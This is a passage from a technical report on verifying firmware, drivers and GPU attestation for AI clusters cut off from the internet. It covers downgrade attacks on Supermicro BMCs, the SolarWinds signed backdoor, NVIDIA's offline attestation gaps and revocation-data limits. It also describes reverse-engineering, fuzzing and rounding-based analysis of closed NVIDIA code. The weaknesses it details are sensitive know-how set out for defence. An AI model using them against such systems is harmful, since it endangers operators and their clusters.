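Even a correct signature check will accept an old version with a known flaw, because the signature stays valid after the flaw is found. Binarly saw this on one of the same boards, the X13SEM-F. While running the firmware that fixed CVE-2025-6198, the BMC still accepted version 01.03.47, which contains that flaw. An attacker could have installed Supermicro's own old firmware and then exploited a flaw the operator thought was fixed.

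Rollback protection usually prevents this with a security version number, which is separate from the release number that customers see. The vendor puts a number *v* in the signed part of the firmware and raises it when a release fixes a serious flaw. The device stores a minimum, *m*, in fuses or in protected memory where the value can only go up. It accepts an update only if

*v* ≥ *m*.

Suppose the flawed firmware has *v* = 4 and the fixed version has *v* = 5. Both will install while *m* is 4. Once the fixed version is running properly, the device raises *m* to 5 and refuses the flawed one. The signed part of the update has to include *v*, or an attacker could edit it. Vendors raise *m* sparingly because a chip has a limited number of fuses, and because customers cannot go back if the new version breaks something.

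This protection needs no connection, so it works equally well in an isolated cluster. But *m* does not rise until the operator installs the fixed version. On a server that has not had an update for two years, an attacker can install any flawed version that the device accepted two years ago.

Supermicro's January 2026 firmware blocks downgrades indirectly. Its new check allows parts of the firmware only in certain positions, and older releases have important parts in other positions. This prevents downgrades to the vulnerable versions, but it may not prevent later downgrades to the January release if newer releases keep the same layout. Ivanov recommends that Supermicro also change its signing keys. Since the BMC takes the public key from its running firmware, a release that contained only a new key would make the BMC reject everything signed with the old one.

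Attestation may not reveal that a GPU's driver or VBIOS has been downgraded. NVIDIA's verifier selects its manifests by the versions in the report, so an old version could match an old manifest. An operator who wants to rule this out should set minimum versions as well as requiring attestation to pass.

### Harmful updates that the vendor signed

In 2020, the American software company SolarWinds sent its customers a backdoor in validly signed updates to Orion, its product for monitoring large networks. Attackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and left a program there. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, let the compiler run, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result as it signed every release.

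The company distributed the affected updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers went further into far fewer networks. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims, and attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nobody noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own network and traced it to Orion.

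In the SolarWinds attack, every customer's signature check worked correctly. Comparing files between customers would not have revealed the backdoor, because everyone who installed the same release had the same one. Reading the source code would not have revealed it either, because the attackers restored the original file after each build. But an independent build from that source would have produced a different program from the one customers received. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

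Isolation would probably have contained this backdoor. It waited up to two weeks after installation, then contacted a server on the internet for instructions, and in an isolated cluster it would never have received any. But the attackers designed it to rely on a server because most of their targets were connected to the internet. Someone who wanted to sabotage isolated clusters could follow Stuxnet's example and put the instructions in the update.

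Malicious drivers can get a valid signature even when Microsoft signs drivers itself. DecryptedTech (2023) quotes a Microsoft statement that several developer accounts had been submitting malicious drivers to obtain its signature. Microsoft suspended the accounts and updated its antivirus software to detect the drivers. Central signing makes signing keys harder to steal because fewer companies hold them, but it also makes Microsoft's screening more important.

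An intruder could do the same to a GPU vendor, which might then sincerely tell its customers that there was no backdoor.

### How to judge a particular check

People who favour relying on the vendor reply that most of these cases are failures of particular products. Nobody broke the mathematics of a signature in any of them. Microsoft could have closed its exception earlier, and one of Supermicro's boards, the X12STL-F, already avoided the January 2025 mistake because its firmware specified the signed regions in advance. Unsigned updates would also be far worse, because anyone who handled a disk on its way to the cluster could replace the firmware on it without stealing a key or finding a flaw in the check. Cisco Talos described thousands of malicious drivers with accepted signatures, but still called the signature requirement the most critical part of the defence against them.

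This is a convincing reason to keep signatures, but it does not show whether the check on a particular device is sound. The checking code is usually another closed binary. Binarly found at least three versions of the check across Supermicro's products, and a customer could not have told from the outside which version a server used. The argument also does not cover SolarWinds, where the check worked as intended and the malicious update still passed.

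A sound check must guarantee that the signature covers every byte of code the device will run from any image it accepts. The device should know which bytes those are before it opens the image, or learn this from data it has already verified. Supermicro's check met neither requirement.

An operator can test part of this on a spare server, without source code. Staff can change one byte in each signed part of a genuine update, or offer the device an older release or an update meant for another model. The device should refuse all of them, and an afternoon of testing is enough to find a serious fault if it doesn't. Even if it passes, its signature check may still be flawed. Supermicro's original check would have rejected an image with one changed byte in a signed region, because the hash would no longer match. Its flaw appeared only when someone also changed the table, which a tester who did not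 know about the table would not have thought to do.

The operator should also ask the vendor when the device performs the check. Supermicro advertised a root of trust for the X13SEM-F, but Ivanov found that it verified only the bootloader at start-up, the small program that loads the rest of the BMC's firmware. Modified firmware that had passed the faulty update check could therefore run at every start. In an earlier case, Binarly had found Supermicro using test keys to verify parts of its firmware at start-up. Supermicro answered that other code also authenticated the image with its production keys. Ivanov concluded from the new flaw that any one step can fail, so a vendor needs to secure them all.

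A review by outsiders who have the source code would be better evidence than tests alone, and a mathematical proof of the guarantee would be better still. Both are more realistic for the checking code than for a whole BMC or GPU, because the checking code is much smaller. The proof would have to cover the code that runs on the device, including the part that reads the image's layout. The proof would not show that the vendor had kept its private key safe, so the operator would still need evidence about who can use the key and how the vendor would replace it.

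Some of this code is becoming public. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, leads the development of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. ASPEED, the leading maker of BMC chips, is adopting Caliptra 2.x and showed several new chips alongside its latest generation in June 2026, according to iThome's *導入Caliptra 2.x安全架構，信驊於Computex 2026積極展現晶片級資安布局，PQC支援亦成焦點* (2026). Outsiders can inspect Caliptra's design even if the BMC firmware it checks remains closed.

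The X12STL-F, the board that avoided Supermicro's original mistake, has an ASPEED chip that supports a root of trust, but Binarly found that the feature was not switched on. Someone with physical access could therefore write untrusted firmware directly to the BMC's flash memory, and the BMC would run it. A chip maker's specifications don't show whether a server uses the chip's security features, so an operator needs evidence about the exact board and settings in the cluster.

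## Can updates and devices be verified without a connection?

A network card with its maker's key stored in fuses can check an update without a connection. Most of the checks an operator runs can also work inside an isolated cluster if staff bring in the right files first. Some of those files stay useful for years, but others go out of date within a day.

| Check | What it needs from outside | How long that stays usable |
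|---|---|---|
| Comparing a file's hash | The vendor's published hash | As long as the file is in use |
| Checking the signature on a package or manifest | The vendor's public key or root certificate | Usually years |
| Getting a fresh report from a GPU | Nothing, since the verifier generates the nonce itself | No limit |
| Checking the GPU's certificate chain | NVIDIA's root certificate | No practical limit |
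| Comparing the report with approved values | A reference manifest for each driver and VBIOS version | Until the version changes or the manifest's certificate expires |
| Checking for revoked certificates | A recent reply from NVIDIA's OCSP service | One day in NVIDIA's example |

Intel (2026) publishes a sample attestation result for Blackwell GPUs in which the GPU's own certificates are valid until 31 December 9999. But the certificates behind the VBIOS manifest expire in October 2027, and those behind the manifest for driver 590.48.01 expire in December 2027. The operator of an isolated cluster still running that driver in 2028 would have to obtain newly signed manifests or accept ones whose certificates have expired.

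Revocation data ages much faster. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows a reply from the OCSP service that lists one certificate as "good" (the alternatives are "revoked" and "unknown"). The reply is dated 11 September 2024, and the next update was due exactly 24 hours later. NVIDIA signs each reply, so a copy on a disk is as hard to forge as the original. The example command saves the reply to a file but doesn't verify it, so staff shouldn't copy the command unchanged into a real procedure.

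### The remote service, the local verifier and Trust Outpost

NVIDIA offers three ways to verify a GPU. In one, a program on the server collects the GPU's report and sends it to NVIDIA's remote service, which checks it and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0*, a February 2025 update to its attestation tools, rates this as the most secure option, but an isolated cluster cannot use it.

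The local verifier compares the report with the manifests on the operator's own machine, but by default it still needs the internet. *Attestation using Local Verifier*, from NVIDIA, lists NVIDIA's online manifest and OCSP services among the components. On a network without internet access, the OCSP request times out and attestation fails, even if nothing is wrong with the GPU. Intel's attestation service can also use a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but that verifier still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

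The third option is Trust Outpost, software that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of manifests and OCSP data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, but NVIDIA offers it only under an agreement. NVIDIA rates Trust Outpost's cloud dependence as "Lowest" and its operational complexity as the highest of the three options.

Trust Outpost may still need some connection. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, the customer configures it with a key that authenticates it to NVIDIA's attestation services, so it seems to work normally as a cache that refills itself over a connection. An operator could perhaps run one copy on a connected machine and carry its contents to another copy, but NVIDIA does not say on its public pages whether Trust Outpost supports this. The full deployment guide is in NVIDIA's software catalogue, for customers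 with an attestation subscription, so anyone considering Trust Outpost for a cluster with no connection should get an answer in writing before signing.

### Is there a fully offline mode?

NVIDIA's public documentation describes most of the parts needed for an offline check. In its *Configuration Guide*, a program can load manifests from an ordinary folder, which staff could fill from a disk. But the guide's complete example then connects to NVIDIA's OCSP service for revocation data, and the guide shows no folder for saved OCSP replies.

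The February 2025 update lets users get around this by changing the address of the OCSP service and switching off the OCSP nonce. This nonce is separate from the one in the GPU's report but works the same way, so a saved reply can't contain the right number. With the nonce off, an operator could direct the verifier to a small server inside the cluster that returns saved replies. But switching off the nonce also removes the protection against an attacker who sends the verifier an old reply.

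The age limit is a further obstacle. NVIDIA's software development kit includes an optional cache for revocation replies. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the cache keeps each reply until a limit the operator sets or the reply's own next-update time, whichever comes first. Even with the limit set to 30 days, the cache would still drop a reply like the one in the example after one day.

Operators could also carry the evidence out of the cluster instead of carrying revocation data in. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* describes a command that saves a GPU's report and certificates to a file, and another that verifies the file later, given the right nonce. Staff could generate a nonce on a connected computer, take it into the cluster, collect the reports and bring them out to check against NVIDIA's live services. This method uses documented features and fresh revocation data, but each round takes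 two trips across the boundary, so it suits a monthly audit better than a check at every restart. The files also identify every GPU and its firmware version, which some operators would rather not disclose outside the facility.

None of this amounts to a supported offline mode. The contents list of NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* documentation has chapters on local and remote attestation but none on working without any connection. In a request to NVIDIA, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user complains that the company documents no caching strategy or recommended refresh interval, and that users have to manage manifests, certificate chains and revocation lists by hand. An experienced team could probably build something that works, but its security check would rely on a design that NVIDIA has never described or tested.

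Staff also need an account to fetch the files. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 its attestation services would require a key and would slow down requests without one. The slowdown should hardly affect a site that downloads a few manifests a month, but somebody has to maintain the account and its key.

### Signed manifests for network cards

NVIDIA publishes manifests for its network cards in a different format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which follows a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, these manifests cover the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX manifests alongside the firmware, so an operator can get the same file from either place.

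A page on the IETF wiki analyzes one of these manifests, for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082. The manifest lists five measurements: one short plain value and four SHA-512 hashes. It does not include the certificate needed to verify its signature, only the certificate's web address and thumbprint (a hash of the certificate). Someone who brings only the manifest into an isolated cluster therefore cannot verify it.

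To check a CoRIM without a connection, staff first download the signer's certificate and the two certificates above it, which NVIDIA publishes on a separate page. The rest can happen inside the cluster:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the signer's certificate and compare it with the thumbprint in the manifest.
2. Check the signer's certificate against NVIDIA's certificate for that product line, and that one against NVIDIA's root certificate.
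3. Use the public key in the signer's certificate to check the signature on the manifest.
4. Compare the measurements from the card with those in the manifest.

Step 1 finds the right certificate but proves little alone, because a forger could write a manifest containing the thumbprint of their own certificate. Step 2 protects against this only if the operator obtained the root certificate earlier from a source it trusts.

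The signer's certificate is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, and this long period suits an isolated cluster. The certificate also contains addresses for checking revocation through the OCSP service or a certificate revocation list, which is a signed file naming all the certificates an authority has revoked. The list is easier to carry in because one file covers every certificate from that authority.

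The IETF's draft has changed since NVIDIA adopted it, and the wiki's contributors had to strip two outer labels from the file before they could read it. NVIDIA noted in July 2025 that only a special compatibility version of *cocli*, an open-source program for reading these manifests, works with its files. Staff can't quickly download a different version inside an isolated cluster, so they should test the whole sequence outside it with the same copies of the tools.

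### Taking in one release

Suppose an operator wants to install a new GPU driver together with new firmware for its ConnectX cards. A reasonable procedure would have eight steps.

1. **Obtain the files by two routes.** One person downloads them from NVIDIA, and another gets them from the server maker or over a different network. They also collect the release notes, manifests, certificates and that day's revocation data, since a missing file means another transfer.
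2. **Compare hashes.** The two copies should match each other and any hash the vendor has published. If they differ, someone may have tampered with one route, or the server maker may ship its own build, which staff should confirm before going further.
3. **Verify signatures.** On the connected machine, staff check packages and manifests against keys they stored earlier, never against keys that came with the download. This is also the moment to check revocation, because the data is at most about a day old.
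4. **Record versions.** The record should contain each file's name, version, hash and source, the certificates that vouch for it, and the date of the revocation check. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which GPUs, VBIOS versions and drivers work together in confidential mode, so staff can rule out a bad combination before carrying anything in.
5. **Test on one server.** After the transfer, staff compute the hashes again and install the release on a single machine. They restart it several times, run a job with known results and compare speed, output and error logs with the old version.
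6. **Deploy in batches.** A fault that appears only under heavy load should then reach a few dozen machines at most.
7. **Attest every device.** Each GPU and network card should match the new manifests, and any that still matches the old ones has missed the update.
8. **Keep a recovery image.** This means the previous driver and firmware, with their manifests and certificates, because a restored machine has to pass attestation too.

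Step 7 leaves out the kernel module because the report on the GPU does not cover it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user who had loaded a modified module suggested IMA or dm-verity, Linux features that work without a connection and check files or whole disks against known hashes as the system reads them.

The last step can fail because a vendor may not support a return to older firmware. NVIDIA warns that it does not support downgrading the firmware for HGX Hopper, its eight-GPU board, to version 1.7.1 or earlier for anyone using its confidential-computing features with version 1.8.0 or later. For these users, a stored copy of 1.7.1 is of little use as a recovery image. The operator should look for such warnings before step 5, and keep a few servers on the old release until the new one has run for some weeks.

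The procedure catches files altered in transit, wrong versions and machines that staff forgot. It would not have caught the SolarWinds backdoor, which the vendor itself had signed.

### How old can revocation data be?

A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one until the verifier learns that the certificate has been revoked. Let *D* be the number of days between the theft and the revocation, which includes the time before anyone notices. Let *T* be the number of days between deliveries of revocation data to the cluster. If the transfer itself takes no time, the cluster can trust the stolen key for at most

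*D* + *T* days.

If deliveries arrive every 30 days, isolation can delay a revocation from reaching the cluster by up to 30 days, or by 15 days on average if the revocation is equally likely to come at any point between deliveries.

In the Stuxnet case, *D* was 172 days, the time between the attackers signing a driver with Realtek's stolen key and VeriSign revoking the certificate. An isolated site with monthly deliveries could have trusted the key for up to 202 days. Daily deliveries would have reduced that only to 173. When a theft goes unnoticed for months, most of the exposure comes before the revocation, and changing the delivery schedule can't shorten that period.

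Delivery frequency matters more when the owner discovers the theft quickly. If *D* is 3 days, trust can last up to 33 days with monthly deliveries and up to 4 days with daily ones. An operator can't know in advance how quickly a theft will be discovered, but one that is discovered quickly often makes the news. A revocation file is small, so staff can carry one in outside the normal schedule.

Staff can also avoid most of the delay without moving anything. The record from step 4 lists every certificate the cluster relies on. With a copy of that list, a connected computer can query NVIDIA's OCSP service every day and alert staff if a status changes. They can then remove the affected file or isolate the affected machine by hand, even though the verifier inside the cluster still has last month's data. The list reveals something about what the cluster runs, so the connected computer also needs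 protection.

Someone still has to decide what the verifier does when its data is old. If it strictly followed the one-day limit in NVIDIA's example, a cluster with monthly deliveries could attest its GPUs on about one day in 30. In full confidential mode, a GPU that restarted on any other day would accept no work until someone marked it ready by hand, and staff who do that every week will soon do it without thinking. Accepting old data with no age limit is worse, because an attacker who could delay deliveries, perhaps just by causing problems at the scanning station, could keep a revoked key in use indefinitely.

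A sensible compromise is to set different age limits on revocation data for new and existing items. New firmware and newly delivered GPUs should need data from the same day, which is easy to get at intake. For machines already in service, the operator could accept data up to 45 days old, with a warning after 35, so that one late data delivery does not stop the cluster but a second one does. These limits are a matter of judgement, but the operator should put them in writing before the first delivery is late, because by then a waiting training run will create pressure to relax them.

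Operators using NVIDIA's tools face a similar choice over certificates "on hold", a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. NVIDIA's local verifier has an option to continue when a manifest's certificate has this status. An isolated operator might leave the option on permanently to avoid interruptions, but would then miss a warning from NVIDIA about the driver or VBIOS that the manifest covers.

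Whoever controls the cache cannot forge a reply, since they lack NVIDIA's key, but they can withhold a new reply and keep returning an old one that still has the status "good". The user who asked NVIDIA for an offline procedure wanted guidance on this point. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design for confidential computing, makes the platform operator and the security team responsible for the cache. That works for a company that rents out servers and answers to customers. In an isolated cluster the likelier danger is an insider, so it would be better if the people who administer the GPU servers could not change the cache.

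The verifier should reject any revocation data older than the newest it has received, which stops someone from putting back last month's file. The cluster also needs a clock that server administrators cannot set, because anyone who can turn the clock back can make an old reply look current.

### Microsoft's expiring Secure Boot certificates

Expiry is a separate problem from revocation, and 2026 provided a large practical test. Secure Boot, the UEFI check on start-up software, relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that server makers built into their machines. Microsoft lists three that expire in 2026:

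| Certificate from 2011 | Expires | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | June 2026 | Changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden start-up software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | June 2026 | Start-up software from other companies, including programs on GPUs and network cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

A GPU's VBIOS can contain a small UEFI program that drives the screen during start-up, before the operating system loads its own driver. For older GPUs, Microsoft signed this program under the 2011 authority. Tech4Gamers' *Secure Boot May Render RTX 30-Series and Older GPUs Inoperable After 2026* (2025) warned that cards such as the RTX 3080 Ti might stop working once the certificate expired. In February 2026, a customer on Microsoft's community site was still waiting for NVIDIA to confirm whether its GPUs needed any change.

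An isolated cluster that changed nothing in June 2026, when Microsoft's 2011 certificate expired, should still have started as usual in July. UEFI firmware generally doesn't compare a certificate's end date with the clock. Expiry stops Microsoft from signing new software under the old authority, but old signatures stay valid as long as the certificate remains on the server's list of allowed ones. In a question session that Heather_Poulsen (2026) posted, a Microsoft employee said on 1 July, days after the expiry, that the 2011 certificate would continue to validate components already signed with it and that current video cards would keep working.

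Problems start with the next update, because NVIDIA's network-card firmware from February 2026 onwards carries only the new signature. NVIDIA (2025) told owners of its ConnectX-6 Dx cards to add the new certificate to their servers before 27 June 2026, but this deadline does not apply to firmware already on the cards. A server without the certificate might not start if it normally loads its operating system over the network through an updated card.

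An operator could also install the wrong certificate. Broadcom's guidance for VMware servers, *Secure Boot Certificate Expirations*, explains that Microsoft replaced its 2011 authority for other companies' software with the Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and the Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023. An option ROM is the start-up program on an add-in card. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX Family Firmware Release Notes* specifies the Option ROM certificate. A server with only the Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 could start a new version of Linux but still reject the network card. GPU firmware with a start-up program signed under the new Option ROM authority would need the same certificate, although an AI server can usually run without display output from its GPU because the BMC provides the console.

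The most lasting effect of the expiry is on the list of forbidden software. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, points out in *microsoft secure boot certificates expire 2026* that the expired KEK certificate authorised additions to that list. A server without a replacement certificate will not accept new revocations from Microsoft, so an attacker could use a boot loader with a flaw discovered in 2027 even if staff had carried in the update that forbids it. Nothing visibly breaks, so the problem is easy to overlook on a machine that is rarely touched.

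Isolated servers usually get the new certificates in a UEFI firmware update from the server maker rather than through Windows Update, which most AI servers would not use anyway because they run Linux. *Secure Boot CA 2023 Guide for Azure Local and Windows Server* (Vivas Thomas, Cudak and colleagues, 2026) gives minimum firmware levels for Lenovo servers and ways to check that the new certificates are present and active. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* notes that anyone with a Key Enrollment Key on the machine can update both lists. Where the server allows it, an operator can therefore add its own key and approve changes without waiting for Microsoft or the server maker, but it would then have to guard that key as carefully as a vendor guards its own.

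Whichever route they take, operators should keep the 2011 certificate on the servers until no card in the cluster depends on it. Step 5 of the intake procedure would catch a mistake on one server if the test includes a restart with Secure Boot on.

### What would settle the question

Updates can mostly be verified without a connection. Hashes, signatures and manifests all work inside an isolated cluster, and staff can check revocation at the boundary with data from the same day. Repeated GPU attestation without a connection is less certain. The cryptography permits it, and NVIDIA sells a product for it, but the public instructions don't give a complete method.

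Other vendors' public manuals go further. The manual for IBM's *pvattest*, a tool for attesting protected virtual machines on its mainframes, lists an option for working offline and others for supplying revocation lists and a root certificate from local files. A GPU cluster has more kinds of device and more manifests than one mainframe, but nothing in NVIDIA's design appears to rule out a similar approach.

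NVIDIA could settle the matter by publishing an offline procedure and having people outside the company test it. The procedure would need to list every file to carry in, how often to renew each one, and what the verifier does when a file is too old. The testers should start with a server that has never been online and keep it running past several expiry dates. They should also try to fool the verifier by returning an old OCSP reply, turning back the clock, and presenting a manifest whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked. For the last test, NVIDIA would have to publish a deliberately revoked certificate, which would take almost no effort.

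## What can be learned about code that cannot be read?

An operator who follows the offline procedure has code that matches what NVIDIA approved, but still does not know what that code does. Researchers have learned some of this without the source by taking binaries apart, watching what the binaries send to other components, and studying how they respond to inputs. NVIDIA's own staff use the same methods on other companies' firmware and on NVIDIA's libraries.

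### Taking the binary apart

Reverse engineers use a disassembler to translate machine code into processor instructions, then a decompiler to try to reconstruct something like the original source code. Compilation discards most names and all comments, so the engineers have to work out what each function is for.

NVIDIA's attack researchers found 18 flaws in AMI's BMC firmware with only a firmware image from a device to work from. Several of the flaws involved passwords. The firmware encrypted users' passwords but stored the keys beside them, and the time it took to answer a login attempt revealed which usernames existed. The firmware also still had a weakness that researchers had first reported in 2013. Another flaw, a memory error in the login code, let someone run their own program on the BMC without logging in.

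NVIDIA adds that the firmware lacked defences long standard on ordinary computers, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and preventing data from being run as code. Checking for these defences is much quicker than finding a flaw, and a vendor that leaves them out has probably been careless elsewhere.

The 18 flaws are a minimum, because the team may have missed others. BMC firmware is also fairly easy to analyze, because it usually runs Linux on a common type of processor. GPU firmware is harder. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU's security processors as RISC-V microcontrollers, a widely used design that disassemblers can handle, but nobody outside NVIDIA can watch them directly while they run. NVIDIA also encrypts some of the firmware, so disassemblers can't read it.

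### What licences allow

The licence for NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of it, and many other vendors' licences contain a similar term. Whether such a term binds the customer depends partly on the country.

A 2009 EU directive gives lawful users of software some rights that a contract cannot remove. Users may observe, study and test a running program to work out the ideas behind it, and may decompile it where necessary to make other software work with it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System v Belgian State* that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, though the contract can set conditions. It is less clear whether any of these rights cover searching for a backdoor in firmware that works as advertised.

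American law generally forbids breaking technical locks, such as encryption, on copyrighted software. Since 2015 an exemption has allowed good-faith security research, but it does not override a contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering.

An operator with enough buying power can ask for a purchase contract that permits it to analyse the firmware. Without that permission, studying the program from outside is safer, at least in Europe, and is what most academic researchers who work on NVIDIA's software do.

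### Watching the boundary

NVIDIA's user-space driver signals that commands are waiting by writing to a GPU register called the doorbell. It must first request access to that register through the kernel module. NVIDIA publishes that module, so Yan and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, could change it. Their version sets a watchpoint, a CPU feature that interrupts a program when it writes to a chosen address. Each time the driver writes to the doorbell, the program stops, and the modified module copies the waiting commands before passing the signal on to the GPU. Reading the memory at regular intervals would have been simpler but would have missed some commands and caught others half-written.

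The captured commands show driver behavior that CUDA hides from its users. When a program copies less than 24 kilobytes to the GPU, the driver puts the data in the command stream. For larger copies, it sends only the addresses, and a separate part of the GPU fetches the data. On a job that launches 2,000 small GPU programs in a chain, the driver for CUDA 11.8 sent 45,476 bytes of commands, and the driver for CUDA 13.0 sent 2,216.

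An isolated operator could use the same method to record a reference job before and after a driver update. The record would show a copy to an address that the job has no reason to use. However, the operator would have to find a malicious change among legitimate ones, which can be large. In the comparison between CUDA versions, a legitimate update cut the commands to a twentieth of their former size.

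Yan and colleagues tested only one GPU model, the A40, but expect the method to work on others with small changes. They chose not to guess at the meaning of the many commands that have internal NVIDIA names with no public explanation. A launch command gives the GPU only the location of a program, so an observer would still have to disassemble that program to learn what it does.

Gu and colleagues examined the boundary from the host's side. The host can reach the H100's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses, and NVIDIA says confidential mode closes most of it. To test this, the researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads.

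| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The rest | 99.78% |

The test supports NVIDIA's claim, which a customer would otherwise have to take on trust. It does not reveal the purpose of the 1,042 remaining locations, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay open. The test covered only reads, so it does not show what happens when the host writes to a register.

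The team could decode the 1,588 command types sent between the kernel driver and the GSP because NVIDIA's development kit contains their encodings. This let the team see that confidential mode encrypts the commands' contents but leaves the queue's bookkeeping exposed in shared memory. A hostile host could read that bookkeeping to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The team reported this and its other findings to NVIDIA.

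The researchers studied six routes for data between the CPU and the GPU. They put question marks against both the confidentiality and the integrity of CUDA's own route, because the CUDA runtime and user-space driver are closed. That route carries the model's weights, the user's data and the GPU programs. They saw the driver collect two sets of encryption keys, but could only speculate about how it used them. Yan and colleagues' method captures commands from the same driver, so it might fill part of this gap, but they used an A40, a GPU from a generation without confidential computing.

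### Fuzzing NVIDIA's libraries

A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs and watches for failures. Good fuzzers also track which code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new code to alter further. They normally track this by recompiling the program with extra instructions, which outsiders cannot do with a closed library.

*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, both of NVIDIA, 2026) describes a fuzzer that can test GPU programs without their source code. It uses a tool that inserts extra instructions into the programs as they load. cuFuzz also runs separate programs that check for errors too small to cause a crash. In tests on 14 programs, it found 43 previously unknown bugs, including 19 in NVIDIA's closed libraries.

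| Closed library | Writes outside allocated memory | Reads of uninitialised memory | Data races | Crashes | Fixed when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nvTIFF (images) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All 5 |
| nvJPEG (images) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both |
| nvJPEG2000 (images) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | All 9 |
| cuDNN (neural networks) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | None of 3 |
| cuBLAS (linear algebra) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

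A data race is an error in which two threads use the same memory at once and the result depends on which gets there first. The image libraries matter to an isolated cluster that trains on pictures from outside, because an attacker could get in using a picture that makes the decoder write outside its memory. NVIDIA had confirmed the three cuDNN bugs but not yet fixed them.

The clean result for cuBLAS is weak evidence that the library has no bugs. The test program accepted only four integers as input, while the library is a 465-megabyte binary. Tracking which code ran on the GPU helped more with cuBLAS than with any other closed library. It let the fuzzer reach nearly four times as much GPU code, but nobody outside NVIDIA can easily tell how much code it missed.

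Results also depend heavily on the error checkers. An ordinary fuzzer, which detects only crashes, found 11 of the 43 bugs in the same time. cuFuzz may miss races that depend on exact timing. Fuzzing is also slow, because CUDA takes so long to start that a GPU program typically runs at most tens of times a second.

The whole experiment used 8,064 GPU hours, or 336 GPUs for one day. That is a lot for a university but not for many AI clusters. cuFuzz is free to download, and an operator could run it on a new release of the libraries its cluster uses while that release is still on test machines.

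### Reconstructing cuBLAS from its rounding

A fuzzer of this kind would not detect a wrong number if the library made no memory error. In matrix multiplication, that could be worse than a crash, because training would continue. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Yang, Deng and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Meta found a way to check the numbers. Without reading cuBLAS's code, they learned enough about how it adds up terms to reproduce its results bit for bit.

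The method depends on rounding. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, so a tiny number disappears when it is added to a large one. Take *L* = 1,024 and *r* = 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. In this format

(*r* + *L*) − *L* = 0, but *r* + (*L* − *L*) = *r*.

The result therefore shows the order of the additions. In one test on a GB300, a Blackwell product, the researchers summed 576 terms, numbered from 0. They set term 0 to *r*, two neighbouring terms to +*L* and −*L*, and the rest to zero, then moved the pair along one place at a time. With +*L* at any term from 1 to 191, the result was 0. With +*L* at term 192 or later, the result was *r*, except at term 383, where it was 0 again.

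cuBLAS must therefore have divided the sum into three groups of 192 terms, totalled each group separately and then combined the totals. A pair that lies wholly inside a later group cancels before it meets *r*. At term 383 the two halves fall into different groups, so +*L* swallows *r* when cuBLAS combines the totals.

Yang and colleagues used such tests to build their own version of cuBLAS in Triton, a language with an open-source compiler. They compared the two on 110,813 randomly chosen matrix shapes, with ten sets of numbers for each. The results matched on all but 60 shapes, where cuBLAS was wrong. On some extremely long sums, it added only whole blocks of terms and dropped the remainder.

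The reconstruction could also help detect sabotage that causes errors no larger than the rounding differences between NVIDIA's chips and another company's. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes tests that recover the order of additions and the rounding inside the GPU's matrix units, so that an ordinary CPU can reproduce the units' results exactly. Using both the reconstruction and these tests, an operator could in principle repeat a sample of cuBLAS calculations on a CPU and treat any difference, even in the last bit, as a fault. CPUs are far slower, so the sample would have to be small.

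Each reconstruction is specific to one GPU generation and one major version of cuBLAS, and Yang and colleagues warn that even a driver update can change the last bits of a result. They leave more complex operations, such as the attention step in language models, to future work. A library could also produce correct numbers while doing something else, such as copying data to a place it should not.

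### Reviewers who see the source

Some vendors let outside reviewers read source code that customers cannot see. The Open Compute Project started a programme for this in 2023, called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list and shares the source code under a confidentiality agreement. A short public report identifies the firmware by version and hash, so an operator can check whether its own file is the one reviewed.

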